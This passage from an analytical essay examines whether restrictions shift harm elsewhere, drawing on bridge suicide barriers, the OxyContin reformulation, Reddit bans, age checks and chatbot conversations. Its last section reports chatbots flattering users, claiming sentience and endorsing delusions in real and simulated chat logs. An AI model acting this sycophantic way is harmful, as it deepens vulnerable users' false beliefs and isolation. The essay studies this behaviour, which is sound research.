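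The pattern was the same in Victoria. People who died at the West Gate Bridge had travelled a median of 14.9 kilometres from home, compared with 3.1 for other bridges. After the barrier was built, there was no sign that people travelled further to other places. That suggests no other site gained the same reputation, although distances would also not have increased if people had gone somewhere close to home instead. Another bridge in Melbourne did become the most common bridge for suicides, and the authorities put a barrier there in 2018.

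If attachment to a place matters, deaths should not just reappear at a similar place nearby, and in several cities they didn't. Cox, Owens and colleagues (2013) collected the counts in *Interventions to reduce suicides at suicide hotspots*. A bridge in Augusta, Maine, had 14 suicides in the roughly two decades before the city fenced it and none in the 22 years after. Elsewhere in Augusta, there were nine suicides by jumping or drowning in each period. If the 14 suicides expected at the bridge had happened elsewhere in the city instead, the later count would have been about 23.

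In Washington, D.C., a fence went up on one of two neighbouring bridges in 1986. Deaths there fell from 3.7 a year to 0.2 over the next five years, while deaths at the other bridge rose from 1.7 to 2.0, offsetting about 9% of the fall. According to Merli and Costanza, a later study of the same bridge, with 30 years of post-fence data, found a shift to other bridges that lasted only one year.

Hong Kong offers a test with a clearer control group. One of its two railway companies installed doors along the platform edge at many of its underground stations, and the other did not. Over five years, suicides fell from 38 to 7 on the first company's lines and rose from 13 to 15 on the second's. Even if both additional deaths were people who had changed railways, they would offset only 2 of the 31 deaths prevented on the first company's lines.

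The evidence from Auckland is less encouraging. The city removed the screens from a bridge in 1996, and suicides there rose from 1.0 to 3.2 a year. After it installed a new barrier in 2003, there were none. A background trend is an unlikely explanation because deaths rose after the screens were removed and stopped after the new barrier was installed. But Cox and colleagues report no change in jumping suicides across Auckland as a whole. Two or three deaths a year may have been too few to notice in the city's total, or people who used the bridge while it had no barrier may otherwise have gone to another site.

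Researchers compared Swiss regions that had a bridge known for suicides with regions that had none. They estimated that about a third of the people who jump from such bridges would jump from another structure if the bridge weren't there, which gives a rough value for s. Merli and Costanza add that men in regions without such a bridge seemed to use a different method instead, but women did not. The regions may differ in other ways, but a third is within the range that the pooled studies allow.

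### The Golden Gate net

Workers finished a steel net at the Golden Gate Bridge in January 2024. *Change in suicides during and after the installation of barriers* (Shin, Pirkis and colleagues, 2025) evaluated its first year. BMJ Group reports that there were 2.48 suicides a month from 2000 until work began in 2018, 1.83 a month during the work and 0.67 a month in 2024, 73% below the rate before work began. KTVU's *Golden Gate Bridge suicide prevention net a success two years in* reports eight deaths in 2024 and four in 2025, with none in the second half of 2025.

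Nobody has yet measured displacement from the bridge. The evaluation could not determine whether people had gone to other places or used other methods, and it notes that coroners may have recorded some suicides as accidental drownings. Two US senators, Alex Padilla and Thom Tillis, nonetheless introduced a bill in September 2026 to help state and local governments build barriers at other sites. Maxwell (2026), in *Golden Gate Bridge Suicide Net Inspires New Federal Barrier Bill*, reports that the bill's supporters cite the fall in deaths at the bridge as a model. A commentary on MDedge had questioned whether the net would reduce suicides overall, since many studies of other barriers found no effect on regional rates. It also acknowledges that jumping and falling account for only 1% to 2% of American suicides, so an effect would be hard to detect.

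The number of people stopped at the bridge gives some idea of what happens to those who no longer die there. Staff, police and passers-by stopped 8.2 people a month before construction of the net, 14.4 during it and 11.0 in 2024. Including deaths, about 10.7 people a month came to the bridge in a crisis before construction and 11.7 in 2024, so the net doesn't seem to have kept people away in its first year. For 2025, KTVU reported 94 interventions and four deaths, together about 8.2 a month, which may be the start of a decline.

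People who are stopped at the bridge may get help as well as time, like those in Seiden's follow-up study, and that could affect whether they turn to another site or method. The net's effect may therefore depend partly on the staff and volunteers who patrol above it. Fully establishing whether suicides have moved elsewhere would require coroners' records for the whole Bay Area over many years. The first four years of Toronto's barrier gave a misleading picture of what would happen at other bridges, and the Golden Gate's net has been in place for fewer than three.

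### Effort without a wall

Some restrictions have reduced deaths without making a place impossible to reach. Cox and colleagues describe a cliff in Dunedin, New Zealand, where maintenance work closed the road for two years. There were 14 deaths in the ten years before, 11 of them confirmed suicides, and none during the closure. That is weak evidence on its own, because the researchers would have expected only about three deaths in two years at the earlier rate, and there would be none by chance about one time in sixteen. Police call-outs for threatened or attempted suicide, which are more informative, fell from 19.3 a year to 9.8. Suicides also stopped at a cliff in Sussex, England, while the road was closed because of foot-and-mouth disease, although that closure lasted only six months.

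At the Clifton Suspension Bridge in Bristol, engineers put wire fencing on the main span only. Bennewith, Nowers and Gunnell found in *Effect of barriers on the Clifton suspension bridge, England, on local patterns* that deaths fell from 8.2 to 4.0 a year. Men accounted for 90% of the suicides at the bridge, and men's jumping deaths did not rise elsewhere in the area. Incidents at the bridge stayed at roughly 40 a year, but staff became more likely to be involved in them. From interviews with staff, the researchers concluded that the fence sometimes delayed people long enough for someone to reach them.

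However, a partial barrier can fail completely. Shin, Pirkis and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of partial restriction of access to means in jumping suicide*, compared four bridges where people could still jump after the authorities had added an obstacle. The researchers withheld the bridges' names to avoid drawing people to them.

| Bridge | What the authorities added | Rate ratio for deaths (95% interval) |
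|---|---|---|
| A, South Korea | A higher fence that is hard to climb, with sensors that alert a rescue team | 0.37 (0.26–0.54) |
| B, United States | Spikes along the top of a low wall | 1.30 (0.88–1.92) |
| C, United States | Fences in front of the seating alcoves only | 1.49 (0.56–3.98) |
| D, Canada | Fences at the entrances and on the main cables | 0.26 (0.09–0.76) |

The two barriers that worked left gaps, as the others did, but differed in how long it took to get past them and how much attention this drew. On Bridge A, the fence slowed people down along most of the bridge and set off a call for help. The city had already tried crisis telephones, cameras and supportive messages there, and 25 people a year were still dying. On Bridge D, the middle of the span stayed open, but the bridge has no footpath and nowhere to pull over, so anyone stopping there would be conspicuous. Shin and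 colleagues suggest that the fences made passers-by more likely to step in, and that closing off the cables mattered because rescuers find it hard to reach someone there.

On Bridge C, by contrast, a person who came to a fenced alcove could find a similar spot a few steps away. In the formula, s could be close to 1 because moving took no effort, and r was 1 because the next spot was just as dangerous. The spikes on Bridge B made the wall unpleasant to touch but added little height and almost no delay.

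The contrast is less certain than it looks in the table, and only Bridge A has enough deaths for a confident answer. The fences on Bridge C were the only measure in place for just 14 months, and the interval is so wide that deaths could have halved or quadrupled. Even after the authorities fenced the whole railing, the ratio compared with having no fence was 0.89 (interval 0.37 to 2.12). The result for Bridge B depends on the starting year. The ratio is 1.30 measured against deaths since 1997, but 0.79 against deaths since 2010, which would be a modest improvement. Bridge D had fewer than two deaths a year to begin with.

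Evidence from other countries is similar. Merli and Costanza report that in Norway, suicides fell from 11 to none at two bridges with full-length barriers, while people continued to die at a third where the barrier covered only the main section. In a Swiss survey of 15 protected sites, barriers reduced deaths by 69% on average, and only tall barriers that covered the whole bridge stopped them entirely. In the pooled estimate from Australia, barriers at cliffs reduced deaths by only 28%, with an interval that includes no effect, perhaps because cliffs are harder to enclose than bridges.

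### Watching compared with blocking

Noticing people in a crisis isn't enough if they can act before anyone arrives. The operator of another South Korean bridge added its safety measures one at a time, so Shin, Pirkis and colleagues (2024) could assess each one separately in *Change in incidents of suicidal acts after intervention on a bridge*. It first installed a system that detects slow or stationary cars and sends out a team. Three years later, it added a rail with rollers that people can't grip.

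With the detection system alone, the team stopped about 16 people a year, up from five, but deaths rose from 3.1 to 3.8 a year. Some of the additional people may have come because traffic on the bridge had grown by about half in 2014, the year before the system started. Without the system, more of them might have died. After the operator added the rail, deaths fell to 0.9 a year, and the team had to stop fewer people, about six a year.

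Fewer people came to the bridge after the rail went up, even though the cameras were still running. If the rail had only delayed attempts, the team should have found more people standing at it. Shin and colleagues conclude that a barrier may deter people before they set out, particularly on a bridge that they can reach only by car and so have to plan for. This is more direct evidence than Melbourne's that a barrier changes which places people think of. But the data came from the company that runs the bridge and covered only that bridge, so they can't show whether the people who stopped coming went to another one.

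## When people did move: opioids, other methods and banned online communities

The clearest evidence of substitution comes from a case in which a drug company made a painkiller harder to misuse. When people lose access to an addictive drug, sellers compete to offer them a replacement, whereas nobody profits when a person turned away from one bridge goes to another.

### From OxyContin to heroin

OxyContin, which Purdue Pharma introduced in 1996, releases the opioid oxycodone over twelve hours. Crushing the original pill released the whole dose at once, which helped make it one of the most widely misused painkillers in the United States. In August 2010 the company began shipping only a version that was hard to crush or dissolve. Patients who swallowed it whole got the same relief as before. As when carbon monoxide was removed from household gas, the product stayed on sale without its most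 dangerous feature, but this time users could tell the difference immediately.

Self-reported misuse of OxyContin fell by about 40% between 2010 and 2014. Over the same years, deaths involving heroin rose from 1.0 to 3.4 per 100,000 people, after changing little for a decade. The timing alone doesn't prove a connection, because states were also setting up databases to track opioid prescriptions, and Florida was closing its "pill mills", clinics that prescribed and sold opioids on the spot.

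Alpert, Powell and Pacula (2018), in *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes*, compared states to separate the effect of the new OxyContin pill from other influences. If the change pushed people towards heroin, heroin deaths should have risen most where OxyContin misuse had been most common. Between 2004 and 2009, the share of people who had misused it in the past year ranged from 0.26% in Illinois to 1.15% in Rhode Island. Before 2010, a state's misuse rate had almost no correlation with its heroin deaths (0.019). By 2013, each additional percentage point of earlier misuse was associated with about 2.5 more heroin deaths per 100,000 people. The national rate before the change was about 1 per 100,000, and the estimate implies that deaths rose by about 2.2 per 100,000 more in a state like Rhode Island than in one like Illinois.

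Other policies don't explain this pattern well. If a crackdown on all opioids had caused the rise in heroin deaths, misuse of painkillers in general should have predicted that rise, but it did not. Leaving out Florida made little difference, and cocaine deaths did not follow the same pattern in those years. Alpert and colleagues estimate that the national heroin death rate, which doubled between 2010 and 2013, would have risen by only 21% without the new pill, so they attribute as much as 80% of the increase to the new pill. That figure is less certain than the comparison between states because it depends on extrapolating to a state with no OxyContin misuse, and no real state came close to that.

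Evans, Lieber and Power (2018), in *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic*, used timing instead. They tested every month from 2009 to 2011 as a possible turning point and chose the one that best fitted the data. Oxycodone prescriptions stopped rising in August 2010, the month OxyContin was reformulated, and heroin deaths began to climb in September. None of the seven other opioids that the government tracks showed a similar downturn, so doctors had probably not become more cautious about opioids in general.

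Florida's new rules on pill mills may have contributed to the rise in heroin deaths later. In states whose residents had often travelled to Florida for opioids, the best-fitting turning point for heroin deaths was October 2011, when the last of the rules took effect. But heroin deaths also rose three-and-a-half-fold in the other states, where the turning point was August 2010.

### Did anyone benefit?

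Both teams concluded that the new pill had not reduced overdose deaths overall in its first few years. Evans and colleagues write that "each prevented opioid death was replaced with a heroin death", but their evidence is less precise than that. They looked for a change in the trend of heroin and opioid deaths combined and found no statistically significant change. Alpert and colleagues estimated a slight increase in total overdoses, but their estimates are also too imprecise to distinguish from no effect. Both results are consistent with complete substitution, a modest benefit or a modest harm.

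Evans and colleagues divided the states into four groups, according to how much oxycodone they had received and how many heroin deaths they had before the change. They used the earlier heroin deaths as a sign of how easy the drug was to find. After August 2010, combined deaths grew more slowly in every group except the states with both heavy oxycodone use and an established heroin market. Among the states with heavy oxycodone use, the difference between those with more and less heroin was statistically significant (p = 0.014).

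So the same restriction, introduced everywhere in the same week, seems to have worked better where the substitute was harder to get. The slowdown is less clear when the analysis includes deaths from 2013 and 2014, by which time the heroin supply was changing.

### Why s × r came close to 1

According to Evans and colleagues, about 0.15% of people who misuse painkillers die of an opioid overdose in a year, compared with 0.5% of people who use heroin. The relative harm, r, is therefore roughly 3.3, so the benefit disappears once about 30% of the people blocked from OxyContin move to heroin.

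Both teams cite a small survey of people in drug treatment, in which a third said they had replaced OxyContin with other drugs in response to the new pill. Of these, 70% had switched to heroin, or about 23% of all respondents. For heroin alone, this makes s × r 0.77. The other switchers moved mainly to other opioids. If those were about as dangerous as OxyContin, the total rises to 0.87, which would leave only 13% of the restriction's benefit.

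This estimate could be wrong in either direction. Surveys miss many heroin users, so the true death rate per user is probably below 0.5%. People who crushed OxyContin were probably also in more danger than the average person misusing painkillers. Both errors would make r too high. But many people in the survey who didn't switch may have kept misusing OxyContin, since some found ways around the new design. Because the new design didn't block them, they should be left out, which would make s higher.

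People in treatment are also not typical of people who misuse painkillers. In a national survey, fewer than 1% of people who had misused painkillers in the past year said they had ever used heroin. A small minority of this very large group moving to heroin was enough to multiply heroin deaths, because heroin had few users to begin with.

Dependence likely explains why so many of the heavier users moved. Someone dependent on an opioid becomes ill without it, and the need grows stronger with waiting, whereas a suicidal crisis often weakens with time. Only 3% of people in the treatment survey said they had stopped misusing drugs altogether.

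Heroin was also readily available as a substitute for OxyContin. Over the previous decades, suppliers from Mexico had expanded from big cities into suburbs and rural areas, often using drivers who delivered to customers. Adjusted for inflation, the price of a pure gram fell from more than $3,000 in 1981 to less than $500 in 2012. Alpert and colleagues found that treatment admissions for heroin also rose most in states where OxyContin misuse had been more common, with about 30 more admissions for each additional death in 2012. This suggests that many people moved to heroin, beyond those who died.

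### Harm that grew for years

Some researchers expected deaths to fall eventually because, although existing users might switch to other drugs, fewer new people would become dependent on a pill that was harder to misuse. Powell and Pacula (2021), in *The Evolving Consequences of OxyContin Reformulation on Drug Overdoses*, extended the comparison between states to 2017 and found the opposite.

Powell and Pacula estimate that the new pill had raised the national overdose rate by 1.7 per 100,000, or 14%, in 2013 and by 11.6 per 100,000 in 2017, enough to more than double the rate. Most of the later deaths involved fentanyl, a synthetic opioid about 50 times as strong as heroin. Powell and Pacula argue that the move to heroin gave dealers more customers than they could easily supply, and that dealers met the demand by mixing cheap fentanyl into what they sold. In states where OxyContin misuse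 had been more common, cocaine deaths also began to rise faster, but only deaths that also involved synthetic opioids, so some of the people who died may never have misused a painkiller.

The hoped-for fall in new users did not appear either. Heroin admissions among people with no previous treatment rose faster in the more exposed states.

If this account is right, r rose as sellers changed the substitute, and a restriction that prevented about as much harm as it caused in 2013 was doing serious harm by 2017. None of the suicide cases has a close equivalent, because nobody was developing a deadlier alternative to a fenced bridge.

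The long-run estimate needs more caution than the short-run one. It assumes that states with more and less OxyContin misuse would otherwise have followed similar paths for seven years, and it implies that overdose deaths would have declined after 2010 if the pill had stayed the same. Powell and Pacula acknowledge that this decline may come from extrapolating the model too far. Geography may also distort the estimate. Dealers east of the Mississippi sold mostly powdered heroin, which is easier to mix with fentanyl than the sticky "black tar" heroin common in the West, so some eastern states may have had more fentanyl deaths whatever happened to OxyContin.

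The harm may have reached people who took no drugs. Powell's *Growth in Suicide Rates Among Children During the Illicit Opioid Crisis* (2023) links the spread of illicit opioids to a rise in suicide among children. In a statement quoted by Reason, Powell says that child suicide rates grew faster in areas where OxyContin misuse had been more common, which is consistent with more adults using illicit opioids and neglecting their children. An estimate of r based only on the users' own deaths would miss this harm.

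These findings don't mean that restricting a drug's supply always fails. Alpert and colleagues point out that the new pill affected only one product, and suggest that policies that also cover its substitutes might do better. Reduced supply may have helped in the case of fentanyl itself. Deaths from synthetic opioids in the United States peaked at 76,000 in 2023, and the yearly rate had fallen by more than a third by the end of 2024. *Did the illicit fentanyl trade experience a supply shock?* uses US and Canadian government data and Reddit discussions among users to argue that a supply disruption could explain much of the fall. The evidence is indirect because traffickers work in secret. The University of Maryland's *Global fentanyl supply disruption led to drop in opioid overdose deaths* adds that controls on the chemicals used to make fentanyl could help, but that few countries can enforce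 them on a large scale.

### From household gas to car exhaust

Suicide methods also have close substitutes. When American gas companies removed carbon monoxide from household gas, car exhaust still contained it, and more families were buying cars. *The effects of detoxification of domestic gas on suicide* examined the years 1950 to 1960. Suicides by household gas fell and suicides by car exhaust rose, but the study found a shift from one to the other only among men.

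Burvill's *The Changing Pattern of Suicide by Gassing in Australia, 1910-1987* found the same shift to car exhaust among Australian men, and no lasting fall in the overall suicide rate of either sex after the gas changed. The abstract reports the shift only for men, so something other than a direct switch may have kept the women's rate up.

Both sexes had lost the same method, so the difference between men and women suggests that men were switching, but men's greater access to cars could also explain it. Men at that time were more likely to drive and to have a car to themselves, so growing car ownership would have led to more exhaust suicides among men even if household gas had stayed poisonous. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need to compare places where the gas changed at different times but car ownership grew at the same pace.

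As in Belgium, gas accounted for too few suicides in the United States for national totals to show whether people switched methods. Lim and colleagues classify the American rate for all other methods as unchanged, but that would be likely even if many of the men who would have used gas had switched to car exhaust.

Car exhaust later became less poisonous too. Lester's *Changing Rates of Suicide by Car Exhaust in Men and Women* reports that the male rate of exhaust suicide in the United States dropped as soon as emission controls arrived, while the female rate kept rising for a time. The number of people who died this way was 2,101 in 1970 and 1,998 in 1980. Women may have been gaining access to cars just as the cars were becoming safer, though this can't be confirmed from the figures.

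In Australia, exhaust suicides fell by 67% between 1997 and 2006, and the national suicide rate fell by 41%. *Relationship between Vehicle Emissions Laws and Incidence of Suicide* (Studdert, Gurrin and colleagues, 2010) found fewer exhaust suicides in areas with fewer cars built before the strict emission laws, which suggests that the laws caused some of the fall. Most other methods declined too, so the laws can't explain the whole 41%. Still, the total fell after car exhaust, the main substitute for household gas, had become less deadly. Sri Lanka's later pesticide bans worked in a similar way, by removing products that people had switched to.

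### The rise in hanging

The problem is harder when people move to a method that no government can restrict much. *Associations between changes in the pattern of suicide methods and rates* (Park, Ahn and colleagues, 2014) compared South Korea, the United States and Finland between 2000 and 2011, using World Health Organization death records. In South Korea, suicide by poisoning declined while hanging increased, and the overall rate more than doubled. In the United States, hanging increased as firearm suicides declined, and the overall rate rose slightly. Finland had no significant change in methods, and its rate fell.

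Park and colleagues conclude that limiting one method may not reduce the total number of suicides if people can replace it with one that is at least as deadly. South Korea had tightened its rules on prescription medicines in 2000 and on pesticides in 2005, so the timing is consistent with people switching methods.

The size of the change in South Korea is harder to explain by switching. The suicide rate among men more than doubled, from 18.8 per 100,000 in 2000 to 43.3. As with the Dutch gas figures, switching could have raised the total only if many people who would have survived poisoning used something deadlier. That is possible, but the low case fatality that Park and colleagues cite for poisoning comes from American studies, and South Korean poisonings often involved highly toxic pesticides. Kim and colleagues also found that the people who died by pesticides differed in age from those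 who died by the rising method, which is further evidence against switching on that scale.

The paper reports a fall in the proportion of American suicides that involved a firearm, which may not mean that firearm suicides declined. The suicide rate for men rose by 18% over the decade, so the proportion could have fallen by 15% without any drop in firearm deaths. When suicides by one method increase, every other method's share shrinks, even if nobody has switched.

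In both countries, years with more hanging also had more suicide, with correlation coefficients between 0.83 and 0.96. This correlation adds little, because both may simply have been rising, as with suicide and unemployment in Britain. Park and colleagues themselves mention economic crises and imitation after celebrity suicides as other factors.

Steeg and colleagues report that, across all the countries with data on safer household gas, suicides by other methods rose in eight, fell in two and did not change in three. Rises are too common to dismiss every one as a coincidence. The Korean and American data show that restricting one method does not protect against a growing epidemic involving another, but they are much weaker evidence that the restriction caused the growth.

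### Communities that Reddit closed

Online communities are more like chatbots than drugs or gas are, because people get mainly agreement from them. In 2015 Reddit, a site made up of thousands of user-run forums, closed several that it judged to be harassing people. Of the two best known, one was devoted to mocking fat people and the other to racism against Black people. Critics of such bans predicted that the members would spread across the rest of the site.

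Chandrasekharan and colleagues tested this in *You Can't Stay Here* (2017), using more than 100 million posts and comments. They compiled lists of hateful terms typical of the two forums, then followed the forums' former members and compared them with similar users. More members than expected stopped using Reddit. Those who stayed reduced their use of these terms by at least 80%. Many moved to other Reddit forums, but hate speech in those forums did not increase significantly.

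Within Reddit, then, substitution was small. This may be because the new forums had their own moderators and customs, so people hoping for the same conversation didn't find it there. Members may also have changed their vocabulary, which a fixed list of terms would miss. The study could not track people who left Reddit, some of whom went to rival sites with looser rules, so the ban may have solved Reddit's problem by moving it to other sites.

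In *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?*, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2021) studied two communities that set up their own websites after Reddit acted against them. One consisted of supporters of Donald Trump and the other of "incels", men who describe themselves as unable to find a sexual partner and often blame women for it. The researchers compared activity and language before and after each move.

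Both communities shrank when they moved from Reddit to their own sites, with fewer posts, active users and newcomers. But the Trump supporters' language became more hostile and showed more signs of radicalisation. The incel community did not show the same overall pattern.

We can't say whether the first of these moves did more harm than good, because nobody has the necessary numbers. If 40% of a community's members follow it to a new site, the harm per person would have to rise to two and a half times its earlier level to cancel the benefit, and we can't determine whether it did from a score for hostile language. Harm may also be concentrated in a few people. If a community's most extreme members might commit violence, a small increase in their extremism could outweigh the benefit of losing thousands of casual readers.

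The 2020 presidential election may also have contributed to the rise in hostility. The Trump supporters' community moved in the months before it, when political argument was becoming more heated in many places. Two communities are too few to average out events like that.

The fall in newcomers may be the most important of these results. Established members know where the community has gone and have friends there, but someone who would have come across it while browsing Reddit has no reason to look for a separate website. Researchers had hoped for the same benefit with OxyContin and did not find it. If it appeared at all, it took longer, because the heroin market was recruiting new customers while a banned forum was losing its main way of reaching newcomers.

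### Age checks on pornography

Since 2023 many American states have required pornography sites to check that visitors are adults. Some large sites comply or block visitors from those states, while others ignore the law. A user who is asked to prove their age can therefore switch at once, with almost no effort, to another site with much the same material.

Lang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?*, used Google search data to measure how searches changed in states with age-verification laws. They compared each of these states with a synthetic control, a mix of states without such a law, weighted to match the state's earlier searches. They registered their plan in advance.

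Searches for the largest site that complied fell by 51%, while searches for the largest site that did not comply rose by 48%. Searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another state, rose by 24%.

The first two figures are percentages of different totals, so they don't by themselves show almost complete substitution. Suppose the complying site had 100 searches before the law and the other had 60. The first would lose 51 and the second would gain 29, so the rise would offset 57% of the fall. If the second site had started with 30 searches, the rise would offset 28%. Smaller sites that ignored the law could also have gained visitors, and some people may have gone to a familiar site without searching for it.

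VPN users, by contrast, still reach the original site, so they evade the restriction without moving to a substitute. This is equivalent to a gap in a bridge barrier. Closing down the sites that ignore the law would therefore not address VPN use.

Search data also can't show who is searching. The laws are meant to protect children, but most of the audience is adults, many of whom object to showing identification. Adults could account for most of the movement, while a 12-year-old who meets an age check gives up. Or teenagers could be the quickest to find a way around the checks. Without separate figures for minors, the study measures how the market responded, not whether the laws protected children.

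Britain began to enforce similar rules in July 2025. The Washington Post reported the following month that sites without age checks were gaining British visitors. Such sites may also be less careful about what they publish, in which case r would be above 1 for anyone who moved. If sites that ignore the law gain visitors, other sites also have a reason not to comply, so the law may cover fewer sites over time unless regulators act against those that break it.

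### What made substitution likely

In the cases with the most movement, the substitute gave people nearly the same thing. Heroin relieved the same craving as OxyContin, and pornography sites are much alike. When Reddit closed forums, its other forums were poor replacements, and the harmful behaviour mostly stopped. But similarity can't fully explain movement, because a neighbouring bridge is very similar to a fenced one, and most of the evidence shows few people moving to it.

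How long the need lasts helps explain the difference. The person at the bridge often needs to get through only hours or days, while opioid dependence lasts for years and an interest in pornography has no natural end. A long-lasting need gives people many chances to find a substitute, and even a difficult search will eventually succeed. Members of a banned community are more like opioid users in this respect, since their beliefs and friendships continued after the forum closed.

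Someone also has to supply the substitute. Heroin dealers and the sites that ignored age checks made money from the people who moved. The banned communities had volunteers willing to build new websites. Nobody gained from directing people to another bridge, and in Hong Kong the second railway company did not want suicides to shift to its lines from the first company's.

Even under these conditions, some restrictions failed less than others. OxyContin's new pill seems to have done some good at first where heroin was scarce, and both communities that left Reddit shrank. The evidence that a restriction can backfire comes mainly from one example, the rise in overdose deaths after 2013, in which people moved to a deadlier product and sellers then made it even deadlier.

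## What a chatbot's agreement adds to a delusion

Bridge barriers prevent deaths because falls are already known to kill people. Researchers have to show that a chatbot's agreement with a delusion causes harm, because the user may already have been ill and might have got worse anyway.

In the formula 1 − s × r, "harm per person" therefore has to mean only the additional harm that the agreement causes, because a user whose chatbot stops agreeing may still be unwell for weeks. Suppose an episode would last eight weeks with no agreement from anyone, twelve with a chatbot's agreement and ten with a forum's. The forum adds two weeks and the chatbot adds four, so the forum's relative harm (r) is 2 ÷ 4, or 0.5. Comparing whole episodes would give 10 ÷ 12, or 0.83, and make the restriction look much less useful than it is.

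### How a belief can grow in conversation

*Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which a user and a chatbot push each other further into a false belief. *Folie à deux* is the psychiatric term for a delusion that two people share and reinforce. The invented man with the porch-light theory can serve as an example.

He first hints at his suspicion by asking whether a porch light could carry a code. He half expects the chatbot to suggest a faulty sensor. Instead it replies as a sycophantic chatbot ordinarily would, explaining how someone might signal with a lamp and complimenting him on noticing.

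The next evening he returns with a page of times. He no longer asks whether the flashes are a code, only what they mean. A chatbot's reply depends on the whole conversation so far, which now includes his growing certainty and its own explanation from the night before. The answer is fluent and confident, as it would be even if it were wrong. It restates his own idea in better prose, but looks like a second opinion. Dohnány and colleagues call this a "single-person echo chamber".

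Meanwhile his sister keeps telling him to change the sensor, and he stops calling her. He can use the chatbot at three in the morning, and its replies never sound worried. Dohnány and colleagues expect this step to matter most for people who find company stressful, because a chatbot spares them the risk of rejection but also deprives them of chances to test their ideas on other people. They add that people with psychosis tend to reach firm conclusions on little evidence, which would strengthen each round of the loop.

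Agreement may not be the only harmful part of a chatbot conversation, since a chatbot that disagreed with a user all night would still keep them awake. Morrin (2026), in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, describes users who drift towards delusions over days or weeks, and points out that they can deteriorate through lost sleep, compulsive use and withdrawal from other people even when the chatbot writes nothing obviously unsafe.

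Real conversations contain much of what the loop requires. For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) collected about 391,000 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, and used a language model to label them. Chatbots ascribed grand importance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5% of their messages. They presented themselves as sentient in 21.2%, as when one wrote, "This isn't standard AI behavior. This is emergence."

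Moore and colleagues also report sycophancy in more than 80% of the chatbots' messages, although a caption gives the figure as more than 70%, perhaps because the chart weights each participant equally. Both figures overstate validation because the researchers counted summarising what the user had just said as one form of sycophancy. Chatbots did this in 36% of messages, but careful therapists do it too.

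There is less evidence that chatbots cause people to lose contact with other people. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 reports that a support group, the Human Line Project, had collected from people who believed a chatbot had harmed them or someone close to them. Social isolation appeared in 57% of the reports and the breakdown of a relationship in 33%. But the form for relatives and friends included a direct question about isolation, and companionship was the most common reason for starting to use a chatbot, so some of these people were probably lonely already.

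Clinicians who coded the reports found delusions in 102 of them, and in 50 of those the chatbot had validated the belief. The other 52 can't be counted as cases where the chatbot disagreed, because the form for relatives didn't ask what the chatbot had written, and many relatives may not have mentioned it.

### A model fitted to real conversations

*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) used chat logs from 19 people to estimate how strongly the users and chatbots influenced each other. A language model classified 390,447 messages, labelling 15.3% of the users' messages and 28.6% of the chatbots' as endorsing a delusion.

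Their statistical model predicts the next label from the earlier ones. For a user's message, in words, it is:

log-odds of a delusion = user's baseline + (weight × influence of the chatbot's earlier delusional messages) + (weight × influence of the user's own)

The equation for a chatbot's message has the same form. Because log-odds are logarithms, adding to them multiplies the odds. At every turn, the model updates each influence by adding any new delusional messages to what is left from before, then shrinking the total by a fixed proportion. If delusional messages arrive faster than their influence fades, the influence builds up. It returns to zero when the user opens a new conversation.

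For each of the four resulting pathways, the table shows how much one delusional message multiplies the odds that the next message on that pathway will also be delusional. These multipliers are based on the estimated weights and decay rates for an average participant. The half-life is measured in turns taken by whoever is being influenced.

| Pathway | Effect of one message on the odds | Half-life in turns | Typical effect across all messages |
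|---|---|---|---|
| User to chatbot | × 3.5 | 0.46 | × 1.3 |
| Chatbot to user | × 1.7 | 0.81 | × 1.5 |
| User to self | × 2.1 | 2.40 | × 1.5 |
| Chatbot to self | × 2.6 | 2.52 | × 3.0 |

The user has a strong effect on the chatbot, but it fades almost at once. The chatbot's effect on the user is weaker and lasts a little longer. If a conversation has had no delusional messages so far, an average participant has about a 5% chance of endorsing a delusion in the next message. One delusional reply from the chatbot raises that to about 8%. If every reply endorses a delusion, the chance rises to about 11%, not counting the effect of the user's own earlier messages.

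The chatbot's influence on its own later messages is the largest influence overall. Mehta and colleagues compare it to a flywheel, because a chatbot that has endorsed a delusion tends to keep endorsing it, and the user then sees the idea in reply after reply. Sycophancy is therefore only part of the problem. A chatbot that stopped flattering its users could still repeat a claim because it had made it earlier.

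Mehta and colleagues tested the view that chatbots merely echo their users by removing the pathway from chatbot to user and refitting the model. The model then fit significantly worse, with a test statistic of 2,988. Chance alone would produce a value above 8 less than 5% of the time. But with so many messages, even a small improvement in prediction gives a very large statistic. The log-likelihood, the overall measure of fit, changed by only about 1%.

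The chatbot's last message could also help to predict the user's next one without influencing it. The labels on the users' own messages were unreliable, since about a third of those marked as delusional were not delusional according to most human raters. The chatbot's messages closely follow the user's, so they add a second, imperfect indication of the user's state of mind.

The labelling may also have created some of the effect. The language model labelled each message with the three preceding messages as context, so a user's "yes, exactly" would look delusional after a delusional reply and harmless after a sensible one. This is partly correct, because agreeing with a delusion endorses it, but it makes the label on the user's message depend on what the chatbot wrote.

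Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that only an experiment could establish cause, and that deliberately drawing people into delusions would be unethical. They also modelled only the chatbots' endorsements, so the results can't show what a correction would have done. All 19 people had donated their logs to research on chatbot harm, so people who soon forgot a strange idea their chatbot had agreed with would have had no reason to take part.

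### Simulated users

Researchers can run the missing experiment with simulated users instead of real people. In *AI Psychosis: Does Conversational AI Amplify Delusion-Related Language?*, Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues (2026) identified 1,166 Reddit users who had posted at least 100 times in forums about experiences such as paranoia and hearing voices. They gave a language model five posts from a user, told it to write in the same style, and had it talk to a chatbot for 34 turns. For comparison, they simulated similar users from forums on subjects such as cooking and engineering.

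A classifier scored the language from 0 to 1 for how closely it resembled delusion-related posts. With each of the three chatbots tested, the score rose by about 0.02 a turn for the simulated vulnerable users and fell by about 0.013 for the others. The rise can't have been steady, because with an average score of about 0.74, 34 turns at that rate would have pushed the score above 1. Most of the rise presumably came early. When the researchers gave the chatbot the current score, the trend reversed, so the replies evidently affected the simulated users.

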